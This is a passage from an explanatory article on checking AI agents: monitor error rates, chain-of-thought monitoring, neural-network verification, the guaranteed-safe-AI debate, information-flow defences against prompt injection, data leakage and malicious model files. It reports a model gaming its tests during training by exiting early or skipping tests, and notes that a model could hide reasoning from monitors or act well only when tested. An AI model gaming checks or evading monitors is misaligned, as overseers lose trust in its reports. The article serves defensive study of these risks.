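and the expected number is four. How much harm they do depends on the rule.

Suppose the user never gives or withdraws consent during a run, and the agent deletes a folder straight after step 200. A single mistaken "yes" at any step makes $C_t$ true from then on. The monitor therefore permits the forbidden deletion in 98% of such runs, even though its test is right 98% of the time. A mistaken "no" matters much less here. If the user consents once, the test has a 2% chance of missing it, in which case the monitor blocks a deletion that it should have allowed.

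For a rule such as "no message contains a customer's personal data", the two errors trade places:

| Rule | If the test wrongly says "yes" 2% of the time | If the test wrongly says "no" 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion without an earlier consent | permits an unauthorised deletion after 200 steps in 98% of runs | blocks a deletion after a single genuine consent in 2% of runs |
| No message contains personal data | raises a false alarm in 98% of runs with 200 clean messages | misses a single real leak in 2% of runs |

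To bring the 98% down to 1%, the test could err only about once in 20,000 steps. Changing the rule is easier. If consent expires after one step, the monitor relies on one test result instead of 200, and the chance of permitting the unauthorised deletion falls to 2%, but users would have to repeat their consent.

Assuming that errors are independent can overstate or understate the share of runs that contain one. A classifier that misreads "tidy this up" as consent will misread it every time, so its errors may cluster in the runs of users who talk that way. The share could be anywhere from 2%, if all the errors fell in the same few runs, to 100%, if they were spread as evenly as possible. A company has to measure errors per run as well as per step to know where its own monitor falls in that range.

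Published error rates for deployed monitors of this type are scarce. One example is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a classifier examines the transcript and blocks tool calls it labels dangerous. *Research Paper Summaries* (2026), a personal digest and so a second-hand source, gives Anthropic's figures for production traffic as 0.4% false positives and 17% false negatives. If errors are independent, a 0.4% false-positive rate would interrupt about 55% of harmless runs of 200 checked calls. A 17% false-negative rate means the classifier misses about one in six of the calls it should block.

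### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

The classifier inside a monitor and the command-risk classifier of requirement 4 are both neural networks, which tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, cites a network for finding polyps in medical images. It missed many more polyps when the lighting changed or the images came from a different medical centre. People at the new centre may not notice the errors, because checking the network's answers would take an expert.

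A monitor on the network doesn't need the right answers. It computes a score from the input or from the network's internal activity and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One simple score for uncertainty is

$$u(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to label $y$ for input $x$. If the classifier gives a command a 55% chance of being harmless and a 45% chance of being risky, the score is 0.45. Other scores measure how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of its training examples.

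Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues call such scores surrogates because they stand in for a property that nobody can measure while the system runs. To test a monitor for correctness, they suggest altering some data and checking whether the monitor flags it as unfamiliar. This is much easier than testing whether the network is accurate on every plausible input, but it shows only whether the monitor detects unfamiliarity. Their paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments of its own.

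Suppose the command-risk classifier labels 1,000 commands, of which 50 are in a scripting language absent from its training data. It mislabels 10 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise 50 alarms, 40 of them for commands the classifier labeled correctly. It would miss 19 of the 29 mistakes, because those commands were familiar. An uncertainty score might catch some of the 19, but a network can also assign 99% probability to the wrong label.

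On these numbers, a flagged command is ten times as likely to have a wrong label as an unflagged one, so an alarm is a good reason to have a person check the command. Neither an alarm nor its absence proves whether the label is correct. Alarms also provide no evidence about requirement 4, which covers all the small changes someone could make to an input, most of which no user will ever type.

### Reading the chain of thought

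A monitor can also read an agent's chain of thought as a stream of events, if the company records it, and may find evidence there that the actions lack. For example, before removing a folder, the agent might write "the user didn't mention these files, but they probably won't mind", which is more direct evidence about the user's consent than anything in the list of commands.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, measured how much this adds. They watched one of OpenAI's most advanced models during reinforcement learning on tasks that required extending a program so that all the tests passed. The model found two ways to pass without doing the work, which were to end the program before all the tests had run or to raise an exception that made the testing software skip them. Both tricks spread to nearly every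 training environment.

Two monitors looked for such cheating. Both used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, with a prompt describing what to look for. One received only the agent's actions and outputs, and the other also received its chain of thought. Both tricks leave recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could afterwards find the true cases with a simple text search and compare them with the monitors' results.

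| Monitor | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Caught overall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| With chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Out of 1,000 cases, the first monitor would miss 400 and the second 50. The second monitor's lower precision is hard to interpret because both monitors had instructions to report any cheating, while the text search recognised only the two known tricks. A "false alarm" may therefore be a real case of another trick. The monitor did find others, such as empty stand-ins for functions that the tests barely covered.

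A text search would now work better than either monitor on these two tricks, and it takes almost no compute. But people can write that search only because they already know what to look for. The monitor that could read the chain of thought reported the skipped tests before the research team had noticed them. Monitors that judge meaning make mistakes, but they are most useful for finding new kinds of violation like this, and someone can often then write an exact rule for them.

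The 95% applies to two tricks that the researchers knew about. They saw few cases in programming tasks that the monitor missed, but they call this impression anecdotal, and no recall figure can include violations that nobody has found. They also leave open whether a chain of thought includes all the reasoning that matters. An agent's failure to mention skipping the tests is therefore only weak evidence that it did the work honestly, although mentioning it is strong evidence of a violation. The figures also depend on how the model was trained. Baker and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfies the monitor can make the reasoning uninformative, and requirement 8 is based on this concern.

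The auditor's logs contain no chains of thought, but they may be enough to check requirement 3. If she knows which commands delete, she can find the deletions with an ordinary search and then read what the user wrote before each one. She can do this in an afternoon for forty deletions, but for forty thousand she will need a classifier and a hand-labelled sample to estimate how often the classifier is wrong.

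## What can be proved from a network's weights?

The auditor can't settle requirement 4 (the command-risk classifier keeps its label when the input changes slightly) from her logs, because most of the inputs the requirement covers never occur in use. If the company gives her the classifier's weights, she can try to prove the requirement, and she may succeed if the network is small.

### Why the obstacle is cost

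The classifier is a feed-forward network, so numbers pass through a fixed series of layers and never return to an earlier one. Each node adds a constant to a weighted sum of values from the layer before, then applies a simple function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The network takes the same number of steps on every input, so the halting problem, which makes it impossible to predict what every script will do, doesn't arise.

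A ReLU is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. For any fixed on/off pattern, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can find the formula's largest value over a bounded region. A network with $n$ ReLUs has at most $2^n$ patterns, so an analyser that works through all of them always finishes with the right answer, but a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns.

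In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Earlier specialised tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to mismatch, corrects the mismatches one at a time, and splits into separate "on" and "off" cases only when necessary. The researchers used it to prove properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

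### A proof by hand

Researchers call the property in requirement 4 local robustness. Suppose a classifier $f$ computes a score $f_y(x)$ for each label $y$ and picks the label with the highest score. It is robust around an input $x_0$, within a distance $\varepsilon$, if

$$\forall x:\;\; \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_y f_y(x) = \arg\max_y f_y(x_0)$$

The condition on the left means that no number in $x$ differs from its counterpart in $x_0$ by more than $\varepsilon$. To prove robustness, it is enough to show that every other label's score stays below the original label's score for every such $x$, so the task is to bound an output.

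Take a network with two inputs, $x_0 = (0.5,\, 0.5)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the label stays the same as long as $y$ stays below 0.3.

The simplest analysis tracks only the range of each quantity. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each at most 0.2, and $y$ is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. No input gives 0.4, because $h_1$ reaches 0.2 only when $x_2 = 0.4$, and $h_2$ reaches 0.2 only when $x_2 = 0.6$. The analysis misses this because it ignores that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same $x_2$. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such methods "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations",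 though it also reports that they work well in practice.

Splitting into cases recovers the lost information:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Formula for $y$ | Upper bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $0$ | 0 |
| off | on | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 0.2 |
| on | off | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.2 |
| on | on | $2x_1 - 1$ | 0.2 |

In the last row $x_2$ cancels, leaving $2x_1 - 1$, which is at most $2(0.6) - 1 = 0.2$. Every input falls under one of these rows, so $y$ never exceeds 0.2 and the property holds.

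### Bound propagation with branch and bound

A real network has far too many ReLUs for such a table, so the best current tools try to prove many cases at once. They carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $h$ satisfies

$$h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

In the example, $l = -0.2$ and $u = 0.2$, so each $h$ is at most $0.5z + 0.1$. Adding the two bounds gives

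$$y \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1 + 0.5(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.1 = x_1 - 0.3 \le 0.3$$

This improves on 0.4 without any split, because $x_2$ cancels here too. It just fails to show that $y$ stays *below* 0.3.

The analyser therefore splits on one ReLU, $h_1$. If $h_1$ is off, then $y = h_2$, which is at most 0.2, and that branch is finished. If $h_1$ is on, the linear bound is still 0.3, so the analyser splits on $h_2$ as well and gets the last two rows of the table. It has examined three branches instead of four. In a larger network, finishing a branch with 50 undecided ReLUs avoids checking up to $2^{50}$ patterns one by one.

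This procedure is called branch and bound. It ends when the tool proves the property for every branch, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time. Some tools split the input region instead. In the example, splitting the range of $x_2$ into three equal parts lowers the plain range bound to about 0.27. Splitting the input region suits the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

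### What the tools solved in 2026

The field has held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The sixth had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The seventh, in July 2026, had 11 teams and 24 main-track benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in all. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Here are its results on six of the benchmarks:

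| Task | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
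| VGGNet-16 images | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

On the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems came from the tiny safeNLP networks, and without them it solved 91%. The people who proposed the benchmarks also chose the problems, and for the CIFAR-100 images and the vision transformers they left out cases that a basic method could prove easily. The 94% therefore doesn't predict how often a proof attempt would succeed on some other network.

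The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGGNet-16 problems, though some of them allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, and linear formulas approximate such products badly.

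Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but the results are still modest. One new benchmark uses image classifiers trained this way. One of them labels 84% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but for only 66% of all the test images could α,β-CROWN prove that the label is correct and stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57% and 35%.

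The competition doesn't check claimed proofs directly. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input, which the organisers run through the network, but a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds such an input. A tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because its proposers had removed most problems with counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second and which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, received none. The lack of penalties doesn't establish that a tool is sound, and the organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that another program can check.

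Rounding is also a problem, because many tools reason about exact real numbers while computers round at every step. An input very close to the boundary may therefore break the property in one piece of software and satisfy it in another. The organisers fixed one version of the software that runs the networks, which makes the results repeatable. Rounding is less likely to affect a proof with a comfortable margin, such as 0.2 against a limit of 0.3, than one that barely succeeds.

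### Requirement 4 with the weights in hand

Of these benchmarks, safeNLP is the closest to the command-risk classifier. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then labels it. The benchmark uses rewordings meant to preserve each sentence's meaning, draws the smallest box around the resulting points, and tests whether the network labels every point in the box correctly. In 61% of the boxes, the network mislabeled at least one point. That point may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof for a box doesn't cover a new rewording that lands outside it. The proofs also don't cover the language model.

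For commands, the auditor may prefer to define "slightly" by the number of characters replaced. A 40-character command has about 6.9 million variants with up to two characters replaced by other printable ones, and she can run a small classifier on all of them. With up to five replacements there are about 5 quadrillion variants, which is too many to run, so she will need bounds on the classifier's output.

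Her definition also has to exclude changes that should alter the label. For example, replacing the dot in `rm -r ./tmp` with a space makes the command delete a folder shared by the whole machine instead of one in the current project. A classifier that labels every command harmless meets requirement 4, so a proof of robustness is useful only alongside evidence that the labels are right.

Given the weights, a definition of "slightly" and a list of commands, she can sort the list into proved, refuted and undecided. The result says nothing about commands outside the list. (Checking robustness while the classifier is in use means comparing one run with another, which raises separate problems.)

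### Why "never helps with an attack" is out of reach

A customer might want a broader guarantee, that the language model inside the agent never helps with a cyberattack. Nobody has a formal definition of "helps" or "attack". A proof also needs a set of forbidden outputs, and here that set depends on facts about the user. A network's administrator and an attacker may send identical requests for a script that finds open ports, which the administrator needs for routine work and the attacker needs to prepare a break-in.

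Even with a definition, the input region would be enormous, because this promise covers every prompt, whereas local robustness covers only the inputs near a given one. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and most of them are not close to any example the company could examine.

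The model also generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes through the network. If the analysis can't rule out a second possible token at each step, it must consider $2^{500}$ answers. This is still a finite computation if the answer's length is limited. But the agent also runs scripts, and whether a script does damage depends on code and machines outside the weights, so the halting problem applies again.

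*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main proof techniques still apply only to small networks, and that no adequate mathematical model yet exists for the space of tokens and the changes that preserve meaning. But it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) tries to use formal language theory by relating transformers to simpler machines. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to put a rigorous upper bound on the probability of a rare bad output, which could be useful where certainty is unattainable. All of these approaches would still require someone to define a bad output.

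### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think the field should attempt much larger proofs anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of powerful systems supply a mathematical model of how their system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that gives a checkable guarantee that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation would also count as a guarantee.

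Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't justify enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Testing also relies on future inputs resembling past ones, and a system that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. They compare the situation with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than formal proof, and bridge engineers can measure the loads and materials they work with.

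Let $M$ be the set of worlds that the model allows, $S$ the system and $\varphi$ the set of acceptable outcomes. A full proof in this programme establishes

$$\forall w \in M:\;\; \mathrm{Outcome}(S, w) \in \varphi$$

For such a proof to guarantee that nobody gets hurt, the real world must be in $M$, and $\varphi$ must exclude every harmful outcome. The verifier cannot check either condition. For example, one VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80 of its problems. But the drone's motion in those problems comes from a neural network trained to imitate the physics. If the imitation is wrong somewhere, the drone could crash despite a valid proof.

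The gap is much wider when the model has to include people. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the programme, asks how anyone could produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, and point to theoretical proposals and to definitions for particular settings.

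A critic quoted in the same discussion calls it "risible" to claim that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. This is too sweeping, since a proof about ACAS Xu is not trivial. It does look right for a general-purpose agent that deals with people, where writing an adequate $M$ and $\varphi$ may be as hard as the original safety problem. The critic likes runtime monitoring but finds it pointless for people who believe they have a guarantee. That objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the world stays inside $M$, and a monitor can detect when it has left. Another participant agrees with most of the criticism but still expects the programme to help with software security, where the "world" is mostly code.

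### What interpretability offers instead

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. A researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears when a command deletes files, suppress it, and see whether the classifier stops labelling such commands risky. This tests an explanation on some inputs but does not establish a bound for all of them. It can still reveal that the classifier relies on the letters "rm" rather than on what the command does, a fault that a robustness proof could miss.

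Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that such explanations might one day support numerical estimates, much as engineers combine the failure rates of parts. If two mechanisms inside a model each miss one attack in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss one attack in a million. But two mechanisms in one network learned from the same data, so researchers would have to demonstrate that independence.

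## What can static analysis and review settle in the code around a model?

Researchers can prove very little about a large language model from its weights, but the model in the coding agent can act only through ordinary software. People wrote the list of tools, the test that decides which calls need approval, the function that writes the log, and the network settings. A static analyzer or a human reviewer can check claims about these parts by reading them.

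Requirement 9 (the sandbox has no route to the internet) is such a claim. The auditor can list every connection that the settings permit and trace where each one leads. She doesn't need the weights or a log, but she must confirm that the running sandbox uses the settings she read. Requirement 5 (text from the web cannot choose who receives a message) takes more work to check, because web text can pass through many lines of code before it reaches a message.

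### Following web text through ten lines of code

Suppose a user gives the agent a link and asks it to send somebody a summary of the page. The user can type the recipient's address or tell the agent to send the summary to the page's author.

```
 1  request = read_user_request()
 2  page    = fetch_web(request.link)
 3  summary = model("Summarise this page.", page)
 4  contact = model("Find the author's address.", page)
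 5  if request.write_to_author:
 6      to = contact
 7  else:
 8      to = request.address
 9  body = "Summary: " + summary
10  send(to, body)
```

The analyser labels every value as trusted or untrusted. The user's request starts as trusted, and anything that `fetch_web` returns starts as untrusted. A value computed from other values is untrusted if any of them is.

| Line | Value | Label | Reason |
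|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `request` | trusted | comes from the user |
| 2 | `page` | untrusted | comes from the web |
| 3 | `summary` | untrusted | depends on `page` |
| 4 | `contact` | untrusted | depends on `page` |
| 6 | `to` | untrusted | copies `contact` |
| 8 | `to` | trusted | copies part of `request` |
| 9 | `body` | untrusted | contains `summary` |
| 10 | `to` | untrusted | may come from line 6 |

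The recipient passed to `send` must be trusted, but the body may have either label. The analyser can't determine which option the user will pick, so it has to allow for both at line 10 and rejects the program. If the company drops the "write to the author" option, so that `to` is always `request.address`, the analyser accepts the program even though the body still contains web text.

Tracking copies alone is not enough for requirement 5. Suppose another version uses the model to check whether the page reports an emergency, then sends the summary to the user's manager if so and to a colleague if not. This version passes because both addresses came from the user, even though the page's content determines which one is used. To catch this, the analyser must also mark a value as untrusted if the program sets it inside a branch whose condition is untrusted. Copying is called an explicit flow, and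 influence through a branch is called an implicit flow.

### Why the result holds for any weights

The analyser has no information about how `model` works, only about what goes into it. Write $\ell(x) = 0$ if $x$ is trusted and $\ell(x) = 1$ if it is untrusted. For a model $M$ with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the rule is

$$\ell\big(M(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big) = \max_i \ell(x_i)$$

This assumes that the model may copy any part of the page into its answer or obey any instruction on it. The result therefore holds for every possible $M$, including a badly trained or sabotaged one. In the repaired program, nothing that depends on the page reaches `to`, so no setting of the weights can put an address from the page there. A larger model doesn't slow this analysis, though it can slow a proof about the weights.

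The result depends on some facts about the code. `model` must only return text, because calling `send` directly would bypass the labels. It must also keep nothing between calls, or it could use the page from line 3 when it later answers a trusted question. The result covers only text that the agent fetches during the task, not the web text that was probably in the model's training data. The model could still pick the wrong person by misreading the user's request, but that wouldn't break requirement 5.

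The drawback is false alarms. In an ordinary agent, the model reads everything in one conversation and chooses each tool call as it goes. Once the conversation contains a web page, the analyser has to treat every recipient the model names as untrusted and reject every later message. Two designs from 2025 restructure the agent to avoid this.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built CaMeL (2025) around two language models. As *CaMeLoT* describes the design, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, much like the ten lines above. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text when the program calls it and returns a value. Instructions hidden in a web page can therefore change a value in the program but not its steps. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from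 and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short policy function uses these records to allow or deny the call.

AgentDojo tests such defences on 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with attacks that hide instructions in the data the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the resulting drop in completed tasks comparatively modest. The drop can be larger with a weaker model. In *CaMeLoT*'s tests without attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL and the paper's extension of it blocked the same 17 harmless tasks, none of them in the travel setting. In another 22 tasks, the program ran under both systems but didn't do what the user wanted.

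*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the model still chooses each step as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, so the conversation stays trusted. The model can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model to extract something from it. For example, if a user wants a calendar entry if any email asks for a meeting, the planning model needs only a yes or no. A company using FIDES can choose to let that answer through, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

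With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. This result doesn't show that the labels were complete, because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The test therefore couldn't reveal an attack through a field wrongly labelled as trusted.

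The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The middle column shows how much adding checks lowers the performance of an agent that keeps everything in one conversation. FIDES recovers part of the loss except in travel, where the policies allow many tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text.

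Many of the lost banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Any system that stops untrusted text from directing payments has to refuse these, just as the analyser refused "write to the author". In other tasks, GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A better model can recover tasks lost to such mistakes, but not tasks that the policy forbids. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

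FIDES guarantees only that no forbidden explicit flows occur. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee, defined in the next section, that also covers implicit flows, but judged it too restrictive in practice. If the company lets yes-or-no answers through, the content of a web page could still determine which of two trusted people receives a message. Requirement 5 forbids this, so the company must either keep such answers from affecting who receives the message or reword the requirement.

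### Which checks happen before the run

CaMeL and FIDES track labels and apply their policies while the agent runs. But CaMeL's program is complete before any tool runs, so a static checker can analyse it in advance. *CaMeLoT* does this by turning the program into a finite-state machine and checking every path. In its example, a program reads a channel's messages, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's address in them, and sends a message to that address. The checker rejects this program and returns the offending path to the privileged model, which tries to write a better program.

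*CaMeLoT* could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this way. The other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can open a shared file. The checker keeps the state machine finite by assuming that any loop can repeat any number of times, so it may block some safe programs.

Checking a program before it runs can also settle some liveness rules. One rule in *CaMeLoT* requires that every incident ticket the agent opens is later resolved or escalated. An analyser can check this by following every path of the program to its end. The same method could show that every path ends with a reply to the user (requirement 2), provided that every tool call eventually returns.

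Some faults are hard to find before the system runs. *TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2027) studies "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent. It assigns nine safety properties to static or run-time evidence, and reports that static screening misses a significant set of vulnerabilities that appear only when an agent uses the skill. For example, a skill may tell the agent to fetch part of an installation and run it later. Each step looks plausible on its own, and the harmful code isn't in the package.

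Run-time checks also depend on every call going through the policy function and the log. A static analyser can check whether any path through the company's code reaches `send` without passing through both.

### Test data in training code

The same technique works on the code that trains a model. Developers measure a model's accuracy on test data that they keep out of training. If the test data influences training, which is called data leakage, the measured accuracy can be too high. The company might then report an accuracy that its command-risk classifier won't reach in use.

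*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 200 rows of random numbers in 10,000 columns, and a random label for each row. No model can predict these labels better than chance. The code picks the 25 columns that best match the labels, and only then splits the rows into training and test data. The model scores 76% on the test data instead of the expected 50%, because the chosen columns happen to match the test labels too.

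Their analyser follows each dataset through the code. It distinguishes operations that process each row separately, such as filling in a missing value, from operations that combine rows, such as taking an average or choosing columns. It reports leakage if the training data contains something computed from rows that are also in the test data. It also reports training rows that overlap with test rows, and test data that the code uses repeatedly to choose between models.

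In a hand-checked sample, 40 of the 41 problems the tool reported were real (98% precision), but it missed 19 others, so it found only 68% of the problems. Six of the misses involved unsupported libraries, and three involved models that the code saved and loaded again. The tool is also unsound by design because it assumes that developers split their data correctly. It flagged 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks (documents that mix code with its results), including 16% of the tutorials among them.

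Leakage checks have since become available in ordinary programming tools. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) describes a plugin that flags leakage in a code editor and suggests repairs. But *scicode-lint* (2026) found no existing tool that documents a check for temporal leakage, in which a model trains on information from after the moment it is supposed to predict. Someone has to know what the dates in the data mean to find this kind of leakage.

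### Model files that run code

Loading a model can be dangerous even if nobody then uses it. Many developers share models in pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a small program for rebuilding it. That program can call almost any function, including one that runs operating-system commands. If the company downloads its command-risk classifier as a pickle file, loading the file could run an attacker's code on the company's machine before the classifier labels any commands.

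Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, tested four defences on 84 malicious and 252 harmless model files.

| Defence | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

ModelScan searches each file for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Of the nine files it missed, five used functions that weren't on the list, three loaded their harmful code from elsewhere, and one contained an early stop instruction that made the scanner stop reading. ModelTracer, a runtime tool, loads the file and watches for four system calls, so it misses attacks that only read or write files.

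The two loaders instead permit only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has one default list for all models. PickleBall combines static analysis with a run-time check. It analyses the source code of the library that produced the model to determine which functions a normal model from that library needs, then blocks the rest during loading. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still build something harmful from permitted functions, though nobody had observed such an attack.

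A simpler solution is a format that can't contain code, such as SafeTensors, which stores only the weights. But about 45% of the popular model repositories on Hugging Face still included pickle files in March 2025. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a way to bypass "safe mode" in the machine-learning library Keras. Google's security team replied that it didn't consider the mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, though the Keras developers later fixed the flaw. A file that loads safely can still contain a model with a hidden trigger, because none of these defences involves checking what the weights do.

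### What a tool leaves to the reader

Suppose the company's agent looks up recipients in an address book, which the analyser's settings list as trusted. Last month, another part of the agent filled the address book with contacts from web pages. The analyser accepts the program, even though the recipient's address came from a web page. A reviewer who knows where the addresses came from could notice that the settings should not list the address book as trusted.

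| A tool can decide | A reader has to judge |
|---|---|
| whether a value from `fetch_web` can reach the recipient | which other sources contain web text |
| whether every path to `send` passes through the log | whether the log records enough to be useful |
| whether `delete` can run without an approval | which other commands are destructive enough to need one |
| which connections the sandbox settings permit | whether a server that fetches software packages counts as a route to the internet |

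The entries in the left column are narrow questions about named functions and settings. Tools do much worse on a broad question such as "is this code secure?". *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared security analysers' warnings with evidence of real flaws, such as successful attacks, in code written by language models. The analysers found little of the insecure code, and code with a warning was barely more likely to be insecure than code picked at random. On one benchmark they found 80% to 94% of the insecure code, but its creators had chosen the tasks because analysers raise warnings on them.

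### How well review works

Some questions need a human reviewer, but few studies directly measure how often reviewers find faults. The leakage study offers one small measurement. One of its researchers labelled 100 notebooks by hand, and a trained data scientist helped settle the cases where those labels disagreed with the tool. The hand labels were wrong in 7 notebooks. The true number may be higher, because nobody rechecked the notebooks on which the tool and the researcher agreed. The researcher was also searching carefully for three known faults, so the result probably overstates how well a busy reviewer does.

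The evidence on AI review is also indirect. *SpecDetect4ML* (2025) presents a static analyser that found 88% of suspicious patterns in machine-learning code, with a precision of 90%. Language models given a simple prompt, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, had similar precision but missed far more. The paper calls this use of models a conservative baseline, so an agent that can search the code and run tests might do better. Models may be more useful for sorting an analyser's warnings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports, from a survey of earlier work, that models can remove most false alarms, but that coding agents may also discard warnings about real vulnerabilities.

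Reviewers can only find defects in code they read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output per developer, measured in merged pull requests (accepted changes to the code), had roughly doubled by April 2026, when about 90% of the changes were labelled as written by AI.

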